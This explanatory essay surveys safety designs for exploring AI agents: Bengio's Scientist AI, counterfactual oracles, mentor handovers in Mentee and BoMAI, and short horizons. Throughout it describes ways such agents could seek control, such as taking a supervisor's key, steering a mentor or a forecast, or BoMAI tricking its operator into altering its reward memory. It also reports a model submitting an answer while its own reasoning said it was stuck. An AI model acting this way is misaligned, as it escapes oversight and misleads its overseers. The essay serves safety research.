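| RoboJEPA | 6,692 hours | None | Moved an object in 27% of trials, with a harder goal |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | None | Diamond in 0.7% of games |
| Mirror, with action records | About 3,000 hours | None | Diamond in 5.5% of games |
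| Mirror, without action records | None | 140 hours | Iron pickaxe in 15.6% of games, no diamonds |

None of the five learned to act from video alone. Each had either records of others' actions or practice of its own.

More video may not be enough for an accurate model of how objects respond to handling. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained models on 300 to 30,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, along with the positions of the wearers' hands and arms. They measured how much the predicted outlines of hands and objects overlapped with the real ones in 150 new clips. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that the score for hands would level off at 86 per cent of the highest measurable value, and the score for objects at 63 per cent. A training method that concentrated on moving objects raised the score for objects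 only slightly.

Dong and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that cameras miss physical information. Weight, friction and stiffness are hard to judge from a picture, the hand covers the point of contact, and forces are invisible. The videos were full of people intervening on objects, so a lack of experiments doesn't explain this shortfall. Touch and force sensors might reduce it without giving the learner any control.

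### Choosing where to look

A system could also choose its data without handling anything, by turning a camera or picking recordings from a library. Suppose one clip in a hundred shows somebody testing the lamp with a coin, and the rest show ordinary evenings. A random clip gives 0.0015 bits on average about whether the lamp controls the fan, while the clip of the coin test gives 0.147. People already select data to improve training. When Assran and colleagues filtered a large YouTube collection to favour scenes like those in established datasets, average accuracy on their video and image tests rose by 1.4 points.

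Selecting which observations to learn from can also mislead a learner. Suppose the lamp and the fan are unrelated, but the learner watches only evenings when at least one of them is on. On those evenings, the fan is always on when the lamp is off, so the two seem closely connected. The learner can avoid this mistake by accounting for its selection rule.

Letting the system choose what it observes also gives it a policy again, and with it some reason to seek control. A system rewarded for information gain would do better with a clean lens, an unobstructed view and a larger library. Restricting its actions to turning the camera or playing a clip would stop it from taking a key to get these things, but the reward would still favour taking the key.

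Eberhardt and colleagues define an ideal intervention on a variable as one that removes the influence of other variables and imposes its own pattern of values. By that definition, turning a camera is an intervention on the camera's direction but not on a lamp in the room. In practice, looking counts as an intervention on the world if anything outside the sensor would have happened differently had the system looked elsewhere.

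Playing an old recording passes this test. Turning a camera in an occupied room may fail it, because people often behave differently when they see a lens pointed at them. Asking for a recording that doesn't exist yet amounts to ordering an experiment for a person to carry out. A robot that drives to the study for a better view might wake the cat on the way, and if the door is shut, the robot has to open it before looking.

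## Limiting the agent to answering questions

Researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. Without an arm, wheels or a camera, it can't open the study door, but people can ask it what is likely to be inside. This restriction removes nearly all the actions an agent could use to gain control, while letting people benefit from what the system knows. But people act on the answers, so the system can still influence the world.

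### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a kind of oracle named the Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero is now developing. It has two parts. The first is a world model that generates causal theories to explain a set of observations. It weights the theories by Bayes' rule, and a theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. The second part, the inference machine, is a neural network that estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X. For a question about an experiment, it approximates an average over the theories:

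P(Y | X) = Σₕ P(h | D) P(Y | X, h)

Here h is a theory and D is the observations. If someone asks how likely the lamp and the fan are to match when a coin toss sets the lamp, the system averages the two theories' probabilities, 0.9 and 0.5, and returns 0.7.

A robot rewarded for information gain would now have a reason to toss the coin, but the Scientist AI would not. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains that when two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right.

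Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three components: affordances, which are the actions available to a system; goal-directedness, which is a preference for some outcomes over others; and intelligence. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the main dangers of losing control, so removing any one should prevent most of them. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only affordance is to return probabilities, and its training is meant to give it no goals. It also has no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan that spans several of them.

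### How agency might return

Bengio and colleagues describe several ways the oracle could become an agent. A user could ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, act on the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. The user and the oracle would together form an agent, even though the oracle's training had not changed.

A contradictory question creates a different problem. The probability of Y given X is P(X and Y) / P(X), which is 0/0 if X is impossible. No answer is then wrong, so a hidden preference could determine the system's answer without making it less accurate. The proposed remedy is to reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely.

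The theories themselves might also contain a hidden agent with a goal. The prior makes such theories less likely, since ten extra bits of instructions make a theory 1,024 times less probable. But the penalty could be smaller than it looks, because any good theory of human behaviour already has to describe agents with goals. Bengio and colleagues expect theories with a hidden agent to lose out to others, but want more research on the threat.

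An agent limited to answering questions can still influence the world, but only through its answers. An oracle that maximised its long-term accuracy could choose answers that make the world more predictable. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle for the probability that a shaky bank will fail this month and prints the answer. If the printed probability is below 50 per cent, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.1. If it is 50 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.99.

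Let f(q) be the probability that the bank fails after the newspaper prints the forecast q. A forecast is self-consistent if q = f(q), which has two solutions, 0.1 and 0.99. Each is exactly right if the newspaper prints it, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give. That choice largely determines whether the bank survives, so giving an answer is an action, even when the answer is a single number.

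| Printed forecast | Actual probability of failure | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.64 bits |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.74 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

If training rewards the oracle for low surprise after publication, the highest-scoring forecast is 0.99, because a bank in the middle of a run is easier to predict than one that might survive. Rhinehart and colleagues' agents froze a bouncing box for much the same reason. The incentive isn't always harmful, because the reward favours whichever outcome is more predictable. If a sounder bank fails 2 per cent of the time without a run and 90 per cent of the time with one, a forecast that doesn't cause a run leads to less surprise on average, 0.14 bits against 0.47.

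Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, leave the choice between self-consistent forecasts to a separate program with explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower probability of harm, which is 0.1 for the shaky bank. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the forecast with the greater uncertainty, the rule also selects 0.1 for the shaky bank. But it can still cause harm, because for the sounder bank it selects 0.9, which starts a run.

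### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts. Their counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism: a subsystem occasionally triggers an erasure, which hides the answer from the users. The oracle gets a score only on those occasions. If an erasure happens with probability ε, the expected reward for the answer q is

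ε × S(q) + (1 − ε) × 0

where S(q) is the expected accuracy of q when nobody reads it. What happens after people read an answer has no effect on the reward. In the bank example, the unread bank fails with probability 0.1, so the best answer is 0.1, and the oracle has nothing to gain from starting a run.

The same rule makes the oracle useful for warnings. Suppose a town has an 80 per cent chance of flood damage if nobody warns it, but will put up barriers if it reads a forecast that high, which cuts the chance to 5 per cent. The counterfactual oracle answers 80 per cent. That is far above the actual risk once the town has read the forecast, but it prompts the town to put up the barriers. The town has to understand that 80 per cent is the risk if it does nothing.

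Scoring the oracle only on erased answers limits its training data. If the system erases one answer in 100, then 10,000 questions yield about 100 scored episodes, and the rest help the users but don't train the oracle. Erasing half the answers would yield about 5,000 scored episodes, but people would lose half the advice, including some that they needed urgently. Long-range forecasts also take a long time to score, since an erased forecast about next year can't be checked until then. Records from before the oracle existed can help, because nobody could have read its answers at the time.

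Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, later concluded that a plain sequence predictor could replace the oracle's reward function. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes another version, which erases answers only in the model that the oracle plans with. Users then don't have to lose real answers, but the oracle's forecast of a world where no one reads its answer is only as accurate as that model.

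Erasure can fail if there are several oracles. Suppose two newspapers each have one, and their erasures happen at different times. When the first newspaper's answer is hidden, the second may still print 0.99 and start the run, so the first oracle's forecast of 0.99 scores well. Each oracle can learn to predict runs that the other causes. Erasing both answers at the same time would prevent this, but the newspapers would have to cooperate. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more broadly that a counterfactual oracle's safety depends on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it internally, and how different oracles interact.

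Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can transmit only a limited amount of information. An oracle that picks one of eight prepared answers sends at most three bits, too few for an elaborate argument or a set of instructions. But the depositors in the example respond only to whether the forecast is above or below 50 per cent, so one bit is enough to start the bank run.

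### LawZero's work in 2026

Bengio and colleagues (2026) try to remove the incentive from training without erasing answers. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and training may not reward, rank or select versions of it for the effects of their answers. They call this consequence-invariant training. Printing 0.99 can't improve the predictor's score, because the dataset doesn't change when the bank fails. The predictor can still answer a question about what would happen if somebody printed 0.99, and it has to answer such questions well to be useful.

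The dataset also separates facts from claims. A measurement or a proven theorem goes in as a fact, while most text goes in as a record that a certain person wrote certain words. The predictor then estimates whether those words are true. It should therefore learn to explain the control-seeking in human records rather than continue it.

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the probability of harm if it answers with the probability if it stays silent. The guardrail withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. Suppose the shaky bank's depositors stay calm if the system is silent, leaving the odds of failure at 1:9. Printing 0.99 raises those odds to 99:1, an increase of 6.8 in natural log-odds, while printing 0.1 leaves them unchanged. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the first forecast and allow the second. The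 paper assumes that silence is the cautious choice, but that assumption can fail here too. If depositors learn that the oracle withholds only alarming forecasts, its silence may start a run on the bank.

A random start and imperfect training might still produce a predictor that misleads its users. The paper defines a predictor as dangerous if using it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. It then sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

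P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, and the main uncertainty is whether R and C are small. To show how small R might be, the paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that does serious harm only if it wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

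Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent. A predictor with a blind spot for slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 mistakes together. If one predictor in 100 had that blind spot, R would be at least 1/100. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Tests alone couldn't certify that R is small, though they could show that it is too large. The bound also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that somebody builds around the predictor.

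So far this work is theoretical. LawZero's research page lists three works, none of which reports results from a trained Scientist AI. The only experimental one tested whether existing language models can detect changes to their internal activity. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it would train and evaluate core components of the system at scale, using computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

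### Choosing experiments by information gain

An oracle that only explains old data will sometimes be unable to tell which theory is right. The 2025 proposal therefore adds a component that suggests experiments for people to carry out. To estimate an experiment's value, the system draws a theory from its current beliefs, draws a result that the theory predicts, and calculates how far that result would shift the beliefs. One neural network learns to estimate the average shift, which is the information gain. A second network learns to suggest experiments, giving higher probability to those with more information gain.

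In the records office, this ranking would favour leverage. Suppose each proposal can cover a full day's work. Looking through the window yields one bit, and so does asking the supervisor to read out one fact from the archive. Taking the supervisor's key and reading all four facts yields four. If the network suggests experiments in proportion to their information gain, it suggests taking the key two-thirds of the time. It would rank that plan just as highly if the supervisor had forbidden it, because the formula doesn't account for permission.

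Shorter proposals would reduce the effect. If each proposal covered only one step, taking the key would score zero. But the system would also overlook any useful experiment that takes a day to set up.

Unlike a curious robot, the network trains on imagined results, so it earns nothing extra when a person agrees to the experiment or when the experiment succeeds. It has a reason to put the key at the top of the list but no reason to steal the key or to persuade anyone to hand it over. That would change if engineers retrained the network on how much its real experiments had taught, because a persuasive proposal would then earn more than an honest one that people turned down.

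Bengio and colleagues foresee part of this problem. They would use the Scientist AI as a guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments, and would exclude plans that tamper with the sources of information. The guardrail would reject the plan to take the key only if its definition of harm includes entering an archive without permission, which the information-gain score doesn't rule out.

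### Advising and acting

Even a safe oracle would be of limited use if everyone preferred agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, for two reasons. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to read its advice and carry it out, which matters wherever speed is worth money. An agent can also become more intelligent by learning which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to spend its computing time.

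A system that chooses its own data can learn from far fewer tests. Suppose one of a cable's 1,024 sections is faulty, and a test at any joint shows which side the fault is on. A system that learns from tests at random joints needs about 1,500 tests on average to find the faulty section, while one that chooses each joint to halve the remaining length needs 10.

But an oracle can choose the joints too, if a person carries out the tests and reports the results. It also needs ten tests, but they may take longer. If a test takes a person an hour and a robot a minute, the job takes ten hours with the oracle and ten minutes with the robot. The delay would matter little for an experiment that takes months anyway, but it could be decisive in trading shares or defending a computer network. The companies have mostly done what Branwen predicted. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading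 ones were increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents.

The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2026) argues that language-model agents currently explore by chance and should instead investigate. An agent may generate many hypotheses about a new material and test them in arbitrary order, without predicting which test it would learn most from. Its trained weights also don't change as the results come in. A curious agent would predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, improve those predictions during the task, choose actions for what it would learn from them, and keep what it learned after the task ends. An open-ended agent would also decide what to investigate.

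The Scientist AI falls short of this standard by design. Its predictor doesn't act, and LawZero plans to add the results of its deployment only to the dataset for a later training run. If a laboratory used the Scientist AI to choose experiments and then retrained it on the results, the laboratory as a whole might meet most of the conditions, though more slowly. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* is mainly about what should count as curiosity, so it doesn't establish how much better an investigating agent would perform than such a laboratory.

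Bengio and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that a system can act without its predictor becoming an agent. People or openly written code can search databases, run tools and gather data, while the predictor only estimates probabilities. Training the predictor on the effects of its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to remove.

An oracle can also check agents that other people build. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The oracle forecasts the consequences, and separate software allows the installation only if the forecasts meet safety thresholds set in advance. The agent keeps most of its speed because it waits for a program rather than a person.

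The check does not change what the agent is rewarded for. An agent rewarded for information gain would still have an incentive to get the supervisor's key, and would now also benefit from finding a plan whose danger the predictor underestimated. The 2025 proposal therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks. If Branwen is right that acting makes a system more intelligent, that requirement will be hard to meet with a predictor that never acts.

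## Letting a human carry out the exploration

The Scientist AI would suggest experiments and leave people to carry them out. A less restrictive design lets the agent act for itself most of the time, but hands control to a person, called a mentor, when there is something to learn by exploring. The mentor chooses the actions for a while, and the agent learns from the results. The main argument for this arrangement is a theorem about what happens to agents that do all their own exploring.

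### An explorer that tries everything

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. This standard is lenient because it ignores past mistakes. A robot lying broken under the balcony meets it, since no policy could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues prove that meeting even this standard requires dangerous exploration. For such an agent, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

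An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would have at least a minimum chance of causing it. Suppose the event is the robot's destruction, and ramming the balcony rail causes it one time in a hundred. By the theorem, the robot will eventually either be destroyed or permanently lose every such opportunity. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose all those opportunities without losing many other abilities too.

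The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose the robot rammed the rail ten times and then gave up for good. Some computable world matches everything the robot has seen, but gives the maximum reward for ever after an eleventh attempt. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that world too, so it can't give up after ten attempts, or after any other number. The robot's chance of surviving 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and for 1,000 attempts it is about 0.004 per cent.

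The theorem needs one assumption about the real world, called "No Heaven", which is that no course of action leads to near-maximum reward for ever. An agent that had found such a course could stop exploring without losing anything. Under this assumption, the agent can still get the maximum reward now and then.

The theorem covers any event, including taking the supervisor's key. An asymptotically optimal robot that keeps getting chances to take the key will eventually take it, even if it has no particular use for the archive.

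An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example that amounts to a machine with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second has a 50% chance of never giving a reward, and otherwise gives 1 per press from some unknown time onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button at the start raises the agent's expected reward per step from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the button has still given no reward by step 100, the probability that it ever will falls to 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore stops trying the second button, and won't discover it if the rewards start at step 150.

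### When to call the mentor

Cohen and colleagues' alternative is Mentee, an agent that delegates its exploration to a human mentor. It is based on Inq, an agent introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019). Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more, and it chooses its own experiments, as a knowledge-seeking agent would. Because Inq is asymptotically optimal, the theorem applies to it. Mentee decides when to explore by nearly the same rule, but the mentor chooses what to do.

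The rule is simplest in a related agent called BoMAI, from Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. At the start of each episode, the mentor takes over with probability

p = min{1, η × IG}

where IG is the information the agent expects to gain from an episode under the mentor's control, and η is a constant. The information can be about the world or about how the mentor behaves.

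Suppose the robot works in the records office under this rule, with η at 0.1 and one episode per day. It doesn't know any of the five facts, four of which are locked in the archive. It thinks there is a 3/4 chance that its mentor always opens the archive and reads all four facts, and a 1/4 chance that the mentor only looks through the window. Watching the mentor for a day would reveal which is true, a gain of 0.81 bits. The facts would add 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 1 = 3.25 bits on average. The total is 4.06 bits, so the mentor takes over with probability 0.41. If the robot expected to learn ten bits or more, the mentor would always take over.

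After one day with the mentor, the expected gain from a second day is zero. If the mentor opened the archive, the robot knows those four facts and expects to see them again. If the mentor looked through the window, the robot expects the mentor to do the same again. The robot stops asking in both cases, although in the window case it still knows nothing about the archive.

Mentee's rule is more complicated because its life isn't divided into episodes, and some lessons take several steps. At each step, the mentor takes over with probability

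β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × IGₘ,ₖ}

where IGₘ,ₖ is the expected gain from a lesson of m steps that began k steps ago, and k runs from 0 to m − 1. Lessons of one step have a total weight of 1/2, lessons of two steps 1/6, and lessons of three steps 1/12. Short lessons therefore count most, but a lesson of any length has some chance of running to the end. When the mentor isn't in control, Mentee takes whatever action it expects to earn the most reward.

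### Why the requests become rarer

An agent with finite uncertainty can't keep expecting to learn a lot. In BoMAI's case, the mentor takes over with probability p, so an episode yields at least p × IG bits on average. Since p is at most η × IG, this yield is at least p²/η. As with the knowledge-seeking agent, the expected total yield can't exceed the entropy H of the prior, so the expected sum of p² over all episodes is at most ηH.

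With η at 0.1 and 100 bits of initial uncertainty, that limit is 10. The agent can therefore expect at most 1,000 episodes in which the chance of calling the mentor is 10 per cent or more. But this calculation uses the agent's own beliefs. The limit that holds in the real world is larger, because it is divided by the prior probability the agent gave to the truth about the world and the mentor. If that probability was one in a million, the limit becomes a billion episodes. The rate of requests still falls to zero, though the proof doesn't show that they ever stop.

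Other designs gradually withdraw help on a fixed schedule. *EAPO* (2025), a method for training language models with expert assistance, passes on an expert's answer with probability 1/s at training step s, whether or not the model could still learn from it.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor would from the same position. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, as well as what its own policy earns, because it observes the results of its own actions. If its policy consistently earned less, Mentee would detect the difference and change its policy. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and that its horizon doesn't grow without limit.

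### A grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Some squares held walls, and others, at least five moves from the start, held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

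The other three agents, Inq, BayesExp and one that used Thompson sampling, did their own exploring. BayesExp explores whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. A Thompson sampling agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than each of these agents and more than its mentor. The other three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee beat its mentor because it could learn where the dispensers were and go back to them, while the mentor only wandered past.

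The experiment shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task. But the mentor in the experiment had perfect knowledge of the one danger in the grid, which a human mentor in an unfamiliar place would not have.

Mentee handed over control on about 6.7 per cent of steps and used some of that time to learn about the mentor. It began with about 391 bits of uncertainty about the mentor over the whole grid, with 15 possible sets of moves on each square, but only about 200 bits about the grid itself, with four possible contents per square. A narrower measure of information might save some of the mentor's time. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) propose that a learner choose between its own experience and an expert's data according to which gives it more information about the best action. They also propose ways for the learner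 to work out when not to trust the expert.

### Who gains from the information

Mentee gets no reward for gaining information, so a robot built this way would have no reason to take the key just to learn what is in the archive. Information gain only determines who acts next. Mentee also plans as if it will carry out the whole plan itself, so it has no reason to hasten or delay a handover.

The robot's task can still give it a reason to seek control. If something in the archive would help it earn task reward, the robot could take the key on a step when the mentor wasn't in charge. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, and they warn that a bad prediction could lead it to destruction while it pursues reward. BoMAI's designers address the incentive to seek control by putting the agent in a sealed room and limiting its reward to the current episode.

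Adding information gain to Mentee's reward would undo much of the benefit. On any step that the robot controlled, its best plan could again begin with taking the key. The robot would also have a reason to influence the mentor's choices. A day with the mentor yields 3.25 bits of facts on average, but it would yield 4 if the robot made sure the mentor chose the archive, perhaps by blocking the window. The robot could also influence when the mentor took over, by going wherever it expected a mentor to teach it ten bits, since the mentor would then be certain to take over. A designer who wants to delegate exploration should therefore use information gain to decide when to call the mentor, but leave it out of the robot's reward.

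### The price of a mentor

Supervising 6.7 per cent of an eight-hour day would take a person 32 minutes, spread over many short interruptions. BoMAI's designers note that many copies of an agent could share one mentor as requests became rarer. They add that the owners could dismiss the mentor once satisfied with the agent's performance, but would then lose the guarantee of further improvement.

Learning can also be slow, because Mentee decides separately at each step whether to hand over control. Taking the key and reading four facts requires five steps in a row. If the mentor takes over each step with probability 0.41, independently of the others, the mentor completes all five only about 1.2 per cent of the time. BoMAI avoids this by handing over whole episodes.

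Neither agent is guaranteed to learn about things the mentor never tries. Cohen and colleagues still expect BoMAI to do far better than its mentor, because people don't learn everything their observations could teach them. They suggest that BoMAI, given enough data about cancer, could propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor knew little about the subject. But some questions need an experiment. If the mentor never tosses a coin to set the lamp, and the agent never has a reason to set it during a task, the agent may never find out whether the lamp controls the fan.

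### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Mentee's guarantee compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap can still satisfy the guarantee. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticise guarantees of this kind in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They describe a problem, "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes the two actions in advance, so no agent can reliably choose correctly without help or prior knowledge.

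Their agent asks the mentor for help when a distance measure shows that its situation is too different from those it has already met. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so the comparison includes any lasting loss from an early disaster. They prove that both the shortfall and the number of requests grow more slowly than time, so the average shortfall and the rate of requests approach zero.

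Progress can be very slow in a complicated world. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the limit on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the limit on the average shortfall per step after a million steps is about 3 per cent when n is 1 and about 53 per cent when n is 10.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make the agent pessimistic about anything new. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. If the agent gives probability q to receiving −L for ever, its expected reward is at most

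1 − (L + 1)q

The mentor takes over whenever the expected reward falls to −1 or below, which happens once the agent puts the probability of disaster, q, at 2/(L + 1) or more. With L at 999, that is 0.2 per cent. In familiar situations, a long run of good rewards has brought the agent's estimate below that level. When something happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that it triggers the loss, so the mentor steps in.

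The paper proves that, if L is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a short program can recognise until a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in the program doubles the required L. For example, if a short program can recognise that the robot is holding the supervisor's key, the robot won't pick it up until a mentor has done so. But each time a mentor picks up the key for a legitimate reason, the protection weakens. It then matters whether a short program can also tell permitted use from theft.

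The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, so that it can learn to match the best mentor. The schedule in the proof requires a lot of mentoring. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent at step one million has a 1 per cent chance per step of starting a lesson, and each lesson lasts about 230 steps, so a mentor is in control about 70 per cent of the time. At step one billion, a mentor is still in control about a quarter of the time.

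Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent would also avoid harmless novelties, including any achievement beyond its mentors' abilities. No computer could run the agent exactly, and they report no experiments. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Language models that have to judge when to ask

Mentee calculates what it stands to learn, but a language model has to recognise that it lacks information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The models could ask a simulated person for this information, but most of the gaps became apparent only after a model had started work. Four leading models from early 2026 passed 75 to 89 per cent of tasks when they had all the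 information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide for themselves whether and when to ask.

In 45 per cent of one class of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The researchers trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It learned to ask better questions and passed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases. Unlike Mentee, this model was rewarded for getting information from a person. It couldn't earn extra reward by creating gaps of its own, because the researchers had fixed the list of gaps in advance.

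*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a learned policy that asks for help more often when it predicts that help would be useful. In a user study, the robot explored better and its supervisors had less work, though the study covered only one exploration task.

Asking is not always the best way to resolve uncertainty. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a controller that tells a language-model agent whether to ask the user, search without changing anything, take a reversible action or take an irreversible one. It scores each option by

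probability of success − λ × cost − η × probability of a critical error

where λ and η set the size of the penalties. A critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation. Unlike information gain, this score depends on permission, so with a large enough η the controller would prefer asking the supervisor to taking an irreversible step without leave. With a small model, the controller raised the overall score on a set of simulated tasks by up to 0.0575.

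To train it, Liu and colleagues copied the simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every available type of action in the copies, including irreversible ones. Nobody can copy a real records office, so a robot working in one would have to use a simulation to learn which actions are irreversible, or ask its mentor.

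## Rewarding only near-term learning

The robot in the records office can learn three extra bits by taking the supervisor's key, but only after it has the key. If the robot counts only what it learns from its next action, this later gain gives it no reason to take the key. Shortening the horizon could therefore let an agent explore for itself while removing much of its incentive to seek control. The size of this reduction depends partly on what the designer shortens.

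### One step, one episode or one memory

One-step curiosity rewards an agent only for the information it expects from its next action. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0 in the standard formula for discounted reward.

Curiosity summed within an episode counts only the information gained before the episode ends. The agent can still plan, so its behaviour depends on the episode's length. In n steps, with n no greater than six, the robot can learn at most one bit without the key and n − 1 bits with it, so it is indifferent to taking the key in a two-step episode and takes it in a three-step one. If nothing in the office changes between episodes and the robot remembers what it saw through the window, two steps are enough to make it take the key from the second episode onwards.

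An "episodic novelty" reward need not limit planning, despite its name. It compares what the agent sees now with its memories from the current episode, and the agent clears those memories before the next episode. If each day is an episode, a household robot with this reward earns reward every morning for entering the same unchanged rooms. If it also counts rewards from all future days, a key to the study lets it earn reward for one more room each day for as long as it runs. If the robot were rewarded for information gain instead, the key would stop being useful once it had learned what was in the study.

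### The key, one step at a time

At first, looking through the window yields one bit of information and every other action yields none, so the one-step robot looks. After that, looking again, taking the key, trying the locked archive and waiting all yield none, so the robot is indifferent among them.

If the indifferent robot picks among the four actions at random, it still has a 68 per cent chance (1 − (3/4)⁴) of taking the key in its remaining four steps. Once it has the key, each reading is worth one bit immediately, so it starts reading. But a penalty of only 0.01 bits for taking the key makes the one-step robot prefer to wait, whereas the penalty would have to exceed three bits to deter a robot that plans all five steps.

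Now suppose the robot thinks there is a 1.3 per cent chance that the key is a dummy, and it can find out by picking it up. That is about 0.1 bits of uncertainty. After the look, no other action earns an immediate reward, so the robot takes the key and spends its last three steps reading. It can expect to learn about 4.1 bits in all, as much as a far-sighted robot would. A short horizon removes the delayed reward for control but not any immediate reward, and a robot will seldom be completely certain about an object it has never handled.

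A short horizon also removes a reason for caution. The ideal knowledge-seeking agent stays away from the balcony because a fall would end its learning. A one-step robot ignores that loss, so it would roll off the edge if it expected to learn 0.1 bits from the fall and less from any other action.

### BoMAI's sealed room

An agent can safely plan further ahead if nothing it does to the outside world can affect its reward before the episode ends. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) based the mentored agent BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) on this idea. BoMAI's reward comes from a person who judges its work, but a designer could use the same arrangement with a curiosity reward.

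BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI tries to maximise its total reward for the current episode, which has a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the computer gives BoMAI zero for every remaining step and ends the episode before the door opens. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

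BoMAI's rewards for an episode are fixed before its words can affect anything in the outside world, so it would get no extra reward from a plan to acquire money or more computers.

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and somebody could change them later. BoMAI might form the hypothesis that its true reward is whatever the memory eventually holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits BoMAI's experience just as well as the correct one, in which the reward is what the operator types. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would alter the number.

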